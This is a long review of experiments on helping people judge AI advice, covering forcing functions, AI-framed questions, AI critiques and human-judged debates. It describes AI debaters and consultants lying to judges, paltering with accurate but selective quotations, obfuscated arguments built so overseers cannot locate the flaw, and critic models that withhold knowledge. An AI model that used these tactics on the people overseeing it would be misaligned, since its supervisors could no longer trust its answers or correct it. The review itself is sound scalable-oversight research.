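A cognitive forcing function is a feature of an interface or procedure that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people form a general impression of whether an AI is competent and rarely weigh each explanation it gives.

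The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and recommended replacements. On a quarter of the meals, the experimenters had it overlook the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it recommended replacing the wrong one. These were plain errors that an attentive person could notice, because an ingredient in the photograph was missing from the list.

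Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, with or without a note about its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided on their own first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw the advice only if they clicked for it. Another group had no AI. The table gives the share of decisions in which people picked the right ingredient to replace. The row for correct advice is an estimate from the published averages, assuming the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals.

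| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and seem to have reduced acceptance of good advice by about five. People therefore became more discerning as well as more suspicious. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, the forcing designs raise accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong.

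Even with a forcing design, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI (27% against 49%). The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making people answer first works better than the other two.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less on average, but not significantly so. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that picked its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that leaves people more exposed to errors.

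The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best overall replacement 11% of the time with a forcing design, compared with 2% when they saw the advice immediately. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier task of picking which ingredient to remove.

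Later work tested whether an interface can also teach people to decide better on their own. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict the choice a person was likely to make and explain how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making assisted decisions less accurate. An AI that can predict a person's misconceptions could also exploit them, so the method depends on the AI being honest.

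### Turning explanations into questions

An AI can also prompt people to think by turning the information it would have put in an explanation into a question, so that they have to draw the conclusion themselves. *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) called this AI-framed questioning. If an argument jumps from one example to a general rule, the AI might ask whether one example is enough to establish the rule, instead of pointing out the jump.

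The researchers asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some received questions from the AI, some ordinary explanations, and some no feedback. The questions made people better at recognising logically flawed statements than explanations or no feedback did. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the project's web page, reports that the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

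The AI in this experiment was always correct, and its questions helped people find flaws in the statements they were judging. The experiment shows that questions can be a better way to deliver good advice, but it did not test whether they protect people from bad advice. People could also have done better on flawed statements because they became more suspicious of statements in general.

A dishonest AI could also mislead people with questions, for example by asking only about the weak points of the correct answer. People might trust a conclusion more if they felt they had reached it themselves. To test this, researchers would need the AI to frame its questions around wrong answers half the time.

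In its design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, Microsoft presents the method as a way to reduce overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. The benefit may also depend on keeping the AI available. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with an AI helped people judge news at the time but did not make them better at spotting false news without it.

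### Showing arguments for both answers

People who hear only an AI's case for its answer may never think of the objections. An interface could instead show the best argument for each possible answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment, partly to check a more hopeful result from earlier research.

In the earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. These people did better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped, which would be encouraging for scalable oversight.

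Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern on MMLU, the set of exam-style questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right, and a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

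They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This simple strategy can beat both the person and the model. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share a of the remaining questions, then

combined accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a.

Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. If a model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, the two together reach 82%. The person gets this gain without evaluating any argument, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. The gain disappears as models improve, because a model that correctly answers every question the person knows does as well alone as the two do together.

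The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. The pattern was also absent from the study's second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. People could not have known those answers in advance, so answering what they knew does not explain the model's benefit there.

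For the preliminary experiment, the researchers chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and were right 55% of the time before getting help. They then talked freely with GPT-3.5, which got three of the four questions right when asked directly. Before this conversation, half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, so they always saw one for a wrong answer.

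| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People who talked with it | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and then talked with it | 73% |

People who only talked with the model did significantly worse than the model alone, while those who had also read both arguments did not. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so this does not show that the arguments helped. The clearer benefit, an exploratory finding, was on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the other questions, so the four-point difference overall implies a gain of roughly 16 points on the ones the model got wrong.

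However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The researchers explain that people who had not read the arguments scored better because they tended to defer confidently to a model that was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have worsened their scores.

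The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model was initially wrong but the person went on to answer correctly. In 20 of them, over a quarter, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the person did not need to catch its error. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Offering half the participants a £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

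Recchia and colleagues stress that their disappointing results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. For example, each side can answer the other in a full debate, but not when they give two separate arguments.

### A second AI that looks for mistakes

A second AI can criticise an answer before a person judges it. Checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding a flaw from scratch. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an OpenAI language model to write such critiques and tested whether they helped people find flaws in summaries.

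The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote others honestly, and the same people wrote misleading ones, each with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to find. Evaluators had the original text, several pages long, and listed as many flaws as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also made an answer key listing the flaws they had planted. They later judged whether the evaluators' criticisms were valid.

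| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The model's critiques helped evaluators find substantially more of the planted flaws, though evaluators still missed more than half. The share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed, so they were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. But they made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

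Evaluators also criticised the other summaries more often when they had help. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of those summaries had real flaws, so the extra criticism was not clearly a drawback. The honest human summaries could serve as a control, but they may also have contained mistakes. To measure how often critiques lead people to reject good work, researchers would need summaries they knew to be sound.

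A critic is useful only if it reports the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. Larger models did write more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. The experiment used 2022 models and did not include a critic meant to protect a bad answer.

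### Whether the results carry over to persuasive arguments

The experiments differ in how the wrong answers arose, and in whether they included good answers that a safeguard might lead people to reject.

| | What was wrong | Good answers included |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar, checking tools | Planted false claims, with no further argument | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | GPT-4's own errors, with its reasoning | Yes |
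| Buçinca and colleagues, forced thinking | Scripted recognition errors | Yes |
| Danry and colleagues, questions | Flawed statements, with an AI that was always right | Yes, valid statements |
| Recchia and colleagues, both arguments | GPT-3.5's own errors, plus an argument for each wrong answer | Yes |
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques | Flaws that people had hidden on purpose, and ordinary flaws | Yes, honest summaries |

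Failures to catch unintended errors probably carry over to deliberate deception better than successes do. If people cannot catch a model's unintended errors after 20 minutes of paid research, they are unlikely to do better against claims chosen to survive that research. Successes show less, because the errors may have been obvious to anyone who looked. However, clumsy deception can arouse suspicion that an unintended error would not, as happened with the aggressive version of Anthropic's misleading model.

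The evidence on warnings is similar for persuasive conversations and plain errors. In the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not clearly weaken debunking, though that AI was arguing for the truth.

The benefit of forced thinking is less likely to carry over to well-made false arguments. In the meal experiment, a person who paused could see that the list lacked an ingredient, but these arguments have no such visible gap. Jones, Danry, Costello and their colleagues all had participants record their own judgment before the AI argued with them, and many participants changed it anyway. Those experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so recording a judgment first may still have helped a little. In the research by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted the misleading advisers somewhat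 better, which suggests that extra thought offers some protection even against persuasion.

A checking tool can catch an invented study or a false statistic, but it is much less useful against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Online research has the same weakness, and the participants who took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation would be especially easy to mislead this way.

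The critique experiment is the best evidence that an interface safeguard can work against deliberate deception, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries were trying to hide the flaws. But the critic and the evaluators both had the original text, which settled most disagreements, and nobody defended the misleading summary. An AI making false claims about medicine or politics could answer its critic, and the person would then have to decide which to believe.

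## Human judges of debates in which one side must lie

In a debate over a question with one right answer, the dishonest debater's case is a planted deception, and the honest opponent is the safeguard against it. In consultancy, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer tells much the same lie, but no opponent contradicts it. Consultants arguing for the right answer serve as the honest control.

A judge gains nothing from general suspicion in a debate, because rejecting one side means accepting the other. The acceptance rate for honest arguments (H) and the rate for deceptive ones (F) therefore add up to 100%. Putting F = 1 − H into the earlier formula gives

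accuracy = (1 − d) × H + d × H = H,

where d is the share of cases in which the first adviser lies. If an equally able opponent always answers, accuracy is the same however often that adviser lies. In a consultancy, accuracy usually falls as lying becomes more common, so whether debate does better depends partly on d, which experimenters set at one half.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, based on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with human judges test whether that holds for the people who would do the supervising.

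### Stories the judge cannot read

In the first such experiments, hearing people argue for opposing answers did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Parrish and colleagues published these experiments in 2022, in one study of single-turn debates and one of two-turn debates, both about hard reading-comprehension questions. Judges could read the passage themselves, but only for 90 seconds.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggested that this was because the debaters in those studies faced at most one rebuttal, so they never had to defend their claims for long, and the judges could not question them. The judges may also have learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments.

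In their own experiment, the questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Debaters could read the whole story, but judges saw only the short passages that debaters quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. After each round, the judge could comment, ask questions, and continue or end the debate. Judges could almost never guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in each answer was within five percentage points of 50%.

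Judges stated a probability for each answer, and the experimenters scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who ends up 99% sure loses almost nothing if right, but about 6.6 points if wrong. The researchers also had GPT-4 act as debater and consultant in some sessions.

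| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were significantly more accurate with two human debaters than with one human consultant (p = 0.04). Human debate was also the only procedure in which the average judge scored better than they would have by stopping at 50% confidence before anyone spoke. In the other three procedures, the penalties for confident mistakes and extra rounds outweighed the benefit of what judges learned.

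Lying human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half the human consultants were honest, as the design intended, judges were right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. Adding an opponent therefore raised accuracy most of the way from the level with a lone liar (60%) to the level with an honest adviser. With GPT-4, judges were instead right more often when it lied (87%) than when it was honest (74%). GPT-4 lied clumsily in 2023, and the researchers suggest that judges who caught it lying could tell which answer was right, but were left with doubts when it was honest.

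The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully randomised. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not design the consultancies until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Practice should have favoured the later sessions, so it is unlikely to explain the consultancies' lower accuracy. Still, a p-value of 0.04 from 19 people who judged repeatedly is modest evidence.

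Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar advantage when the debaters were AI systems. The study used the same collection of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing both sides. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second process picked the one most likely to persuade. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with transcripts capped at 900 words, so neither gave the judge more to read.

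The researchers started with 30 human judges and kept 21 after a test phase. They selected judges for agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, to avoid simply choosing people who happened to get the answers right. These judges erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, compared with 40% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of model judges, whereas making the consultants more persuasive lowered it.

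### A lie made of true quotations

Michael and colleagues published several transcripts, which they picked because they were interesting rather than typical. One debate was about *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide why. The honest debater said Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, while the dishonest debater said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

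The honest debater opened with a late passage in which the two Cubans have been arrested, a cache of small arms has been found, and the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The dishonest debater quoted the scene of the sale, where Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. That quote is genuine and sounds like a direct answer to the question.

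The judge's confidence in the false answer rose from 50% to 70%. The judge objected that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention arms, although it did. If the judge had stopped there, they would have chosen the false answer.

In the second round, the honest debater pointed out the judge's mistake, explaining that Pashkov needed an ambulance to change places with an American colonel in a hospital, and that elsewhere in the story he calls himself short and fat. The dishonest debater appealed to Cold War history and quoted more friendly talk from the sale. The judge admitted the misreading and moved to 60% for the true answer, but still wanted to know how the Cubans had been framed and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

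The honest debater then quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car, where it is later found. Pashkov had stolen the invoice from the Cubans. The dishonest debater, trying to meet the judge's request, quoted the part of the conversation in which Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket, which showed how the frame-up began. The judge ended 99% confident in the true answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not disputed it.

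The dishonest debater was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The quotations were accurate, so a tool that checked each one separately would have passed them all. The opponent exposed the lie by describing the events that the quotations left out.

Another judge heard the same question in a consultancy, with a consultant who defended the false answer. The consultant opened with much the same background and the same remark about disturbances near the United States. There was no opponent to bring up the arrests or the planted invoice, and this judge did not reach the right answer.

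### How judges came to choose the lie

Michael and colleagues read every session between people in which the judge chose wrongly. They labelled the causes of each mistake, often more than one per session. Their percentages imply that these sessions were 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
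| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Honest side said something false and was caught | 8% | 4% |

In consultancies, the most common problem was that the adviser who knew the decisive passage had no reason to reveal it. Judges sometimes drew it out with careful questions, but they had to know what to ask. In debates, the honest debater would volunteer that passage, so judges could usually learn the truth. Most of their mistakes happened because the honest debater argued badly or the judge did not pay attention.

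Some of these mistakes have simple remedies. In a third of the debates judged incorrectly, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's reasoning. The researchers propose requiring one more round in both situations. More skilled debaters would leave out less evidence but would presumably also lie better.

The original proposal was for judges to vote against any debater caught lying. The researchers dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges mostly followed it anyway, so a dishonest debater could win by persuading the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater deliberately lied, believing it would help.

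Judges also differed widely in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. Picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill, because some were lucky. High confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When judges were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time.

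### Claims people already have beliefs about

When a debate is about an obscure story, the judges have no existing opinion to defend. The two largest recent studies instead used subjects on which people already hold beliefs, some of them false, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the session.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had reference sources to cite. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds, and could ask questions.

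Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). But the consultancy average combines two large and opposite effects, one from honest consultants and one from lying consultants.

| Accuracy before → after | All judges | Mainstream beliefs | Sceptical beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% → 70% | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |
| Honest consultant | 62% → 84% | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% |
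| Lying consultant | 61% → 37% | 64% → 29% | 58% → 47% |

(The consultant rows combine figures that the researchers report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.)

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, from which they conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most. Their table instead suggests that the advantage was larger for mainstream judges because a lying consultant did them more harm. Sceptics resisted lies better but accepted honest advice almost as often, so they were not just suspicious of everything. There were only 34 people in each group, and the difference in debate's advantage between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

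Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates. Always reporting 50% confidence, which gives no information about whether a judge is right, would score 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

The published version of the study adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was probably nearer 4 on climate.

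For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They recruited participants online, had each person judge only one claim, and kept 507 responses. Before the session, participants chose between a true and a false general statement on the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft do or do not exist. They then chose between two specific statements that followed from the general ones. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs.

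Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. It had no hidden source text and no tool for verifying quotations. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The honest debater cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably carry passengers that fast, and that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' conflicting claims to judge by.

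| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% → 73% |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small fall after consultancy was not. As in the COVID-19 study, a lone adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate.

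The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect, because this group's starting accuracy was unusually low. When many answers are close to guesses, a group with an unlucky first score tends to do better the next time even without help. Another 232 people read the same kind of debates before discussing them with others. Including them gives firmer evidence that debate helped, with accuracy rising 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, among 324 people. The comparison with consultancy is less secure, because final accuracies of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy could easily differ by chance in groups of 92 and 80.

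Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with a false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with a true one. Neither change was significant by itself after correction for multiple tests. The first group had more room to improve, and most of its members still chose the false statement after the debate.

In a further condition, 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before they read the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment does not settle whether they do.

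### Protecting right answers

Both studies recorded judges' first answers, so their figures also show how an honest opponent helps. The next table gives the share of judges with a wrong first answer who corrected it, and the share with a right first answer who abandoned it.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
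| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 readers) | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. It did better only because more people kept answers that were already right. A liar arguing alone persuades many people to give up a correct answer, but an honest opponent seems to give them enough reason to keep it.

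In consultancies, people corrected their mistakes mostly when the consultant was honest. In the COVID-19 study, 75% of people who started with the wrong answer switched when an honest consultant disagreed with them. After a debate, 45% switched, because the dishonest debater gave people a reason to keep their wrong answer.

Debate therefore has a cost whenever the adviser would have told the truth. With GPT-4o, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing an honest consultant, 37% after a lying one and 70% after a debate. If a single adviser lies in a share d of cases, then

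accuracy with a single adviser = 84 − 47d.

This equals the 70% for debate when d is 0.30, so on these figures debate is better only if the adviser would lie more than about 30% of the time. The threshold is lower, about 14%, with the figures for human debaters from the study by Michael and colleagues, because judges' accuracy with debate was closer to their accuracy with an honest consultant.

Both thresholds assume that judges treat an adviser the same way no matter how often they expect it to lie. If lies were rare, people would probably trust the adviser more, which would make its honest advice more useful and its lies more harmful.

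### Several judges instead of one

A group might catch a lie that one person misses. To test this, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They did this after the experiment, so group members never communicated. The majority's answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the simple majority.

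Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the benefit of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Individual accuracy after a debate was 58.6%, for which the formula gives a three-judge majority an accuracy of 62.8%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Voting magnifies the judges' existing tendency, so it helps when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and hurts when a clever lie has misled most of them. If only 40% of judges resist the lie on a question, a majority of three would be right 35% of the time.

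Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

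Confidence still somewhat predicted accuracy before any discussion. Among people who had read a debate alone or before talking with others, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% overall. A supervisor could accept confident judgments and send the rest for further checking, but at a cutoff of 85% confidence, only 28% of the judgments would qualify, and a quarter of those would still be wrong.

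### Why accuracy varied so much

The studies differ far more in how often judges reached the right answer than in how much debate improved on consultancy. The column on errors removed shows the rise in accuracy as a share of the largest possible rise.

| | Debaters | Evidence available to the judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Errors removed | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
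| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | About 50% | 84% | 68% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations to sources | 63% | 70% | 19% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | 48% | 59% | 20% | 49% |

(The last row again counts all 324 people who read a debate.)

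In all four studies, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But debate removed roughly 70% of errors in the two studies with hidden stories and only 20% in the two about real-world claims. Starting accuracy does not explain the difference, since it was almost the same in the studies by Michael, Carro and their colleagues.

The hidden text probably explains much of the difference in results. When judges know nothing about a story, every relevant fact they learn comes from the debate, and the honest debater usually has a passage that settles the question. People who already have beliefs about vaccines or quantum computers have to give up a belief as well as learn a fact. Parrish and colleagues' null results fit this account too, because their judges could form an impression from the text before weighing the arguments. Debate length seems less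 important, since Khan and colleagues got their high accuracy with three short rounds.

Verified quotations also limit what a liar can do. The dishonest debater in the argument about Pashkov could choose misleading passages but could not invent one. Claude Opus 4.5 could deny that reliable supersonic airliners had ever flown, and no highlighted text proved it wrong. A citation is a weaker safeguard than a verified quotation because it helps only if the judge trusts it or looks it up.

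The liar's skill has also changed. In 2023, GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges did better with a lying consultant than with an honest one. Two years later, judges were right only 37% of the time when GPT-4o lied to them, compared with 60% when the liars were trained human debaters, who had the advantage of a text the judges could not see. The subjects and rules differed, so these figures don't measure how much the models improved, but the early finding that judges easily see through an AI's lies no longer holds.

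Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The debaters in the story experiment thought that about one question in eight was disputable or had the wrong official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% on any judge's accuracy. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements from published sources and did not have experts check them.

These studies differ in subject, evidence, debaters and judges, so comparing them cannot establish how much each factor matters. A more direct test would have two groups of people judge the same AI debaters arguing the same claims, with only one group able to see verified quotations from the sources.

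## What happens as the dishonest debater gets stronger

The AI debaters in those experiments argued only as well as their general abilities allowed. Developers who used debate to supervise AI would also train models to debate, rewarding the winner of each round over many thousands of rounds. Both the honest and the dishonest debater would improve, so judges would benefit only if this training strengthened arguments for the truth more than arguments for lies.

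### When honesty should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected the truth to have the advantage. A lie about a complicated matter must rest on at least one false detail. The honest debater can point to that detail, and the judge only has to check that one. If the liar defends it with further claims, at least one of those must also be false, and the honest debater can point to it in turn. The dispute narrows until the judge can settle it directly.

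If an answer rests on 100 steps, and each step rests on 100 smaller claims, a judge working alone might have to check 10,000 claims, but the judge of a debate checks only one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that the 2018 debate proposal included a proof that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If lies always lose, a debater trained only to win should learn to tell the truth.

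The argument depends on three conditions. The honest debater must be able to find a false claim at every stage. The judge must answer the final, small question correctly. And training must lead the debaters to the best strategies, not just to tricks that work on a particular judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out in 2020 how the first condition can fail. The original proof assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could find any flaw. Real debaters are limited, so a liar can use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can feasibly locate. Guan and Hou give the example of a debater who breaks a simple arithmetic claim into subclaims about discrete logarithms, a type of problem so hard that cryptographers base codes on it.

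Suppose a 100-step argument has one bad step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but cannot tell which. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the bad one. If half of all 100-step arguments are sound and the other half have one bad step, five clean checks raise the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only about 51%.

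When the honest debater can say only that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere, the judge has no good rule for whether to accept the objection, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who always accepts it will reject every long argument, including the correct ones, while one who insists on seeing the mistake will accept the obfuscated ones. More capable debaters do not necessarily solve the problem, because as the honest debater gets better at finding flaws, the dishonest one can get better at hiding them.

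### Making fragile arguments lose

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which the estimate seems most mistaken, and the debate continues there until it reaches a claim simple enough to check.

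In the 100-step example, the estimator could rate every step 99% likely to be true. These estimates imply one expected error in 100 steps, which is the right amount of doubt, without identifying where the error is. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't point to a step where the estimate is badly wrong, so it gains nothing from having hidden the flaw.

However, the estimator could give the same 99% figures for an argument with no mistakes. Each estimate would be only one point too low, but together they would cause a sound argument to be rejected. The protocol therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. It also assumes that debaters need only a reasonable number of stages to break those claims into pieces that a human can judge, and that the estimator plays the best response to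 the prover's strategy.

Li and colleagues deal with stability more directly by letting the challenger win if it shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a question are correct and support it. The table compares the 100-step chain with two versions of that argument, each with 99 papers, for the case where the conclusion is false and the prover has told as few lies as possible.

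| Argument | False parts among those the prover calls true | One random check finds a lie | Five checks find a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 100 steps, all needed | 1 of 100 | 1% | 5% |
| Prover says 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 of 50 | 2% | 10% |
| Prover says 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 of 66 | 26% | 79% |

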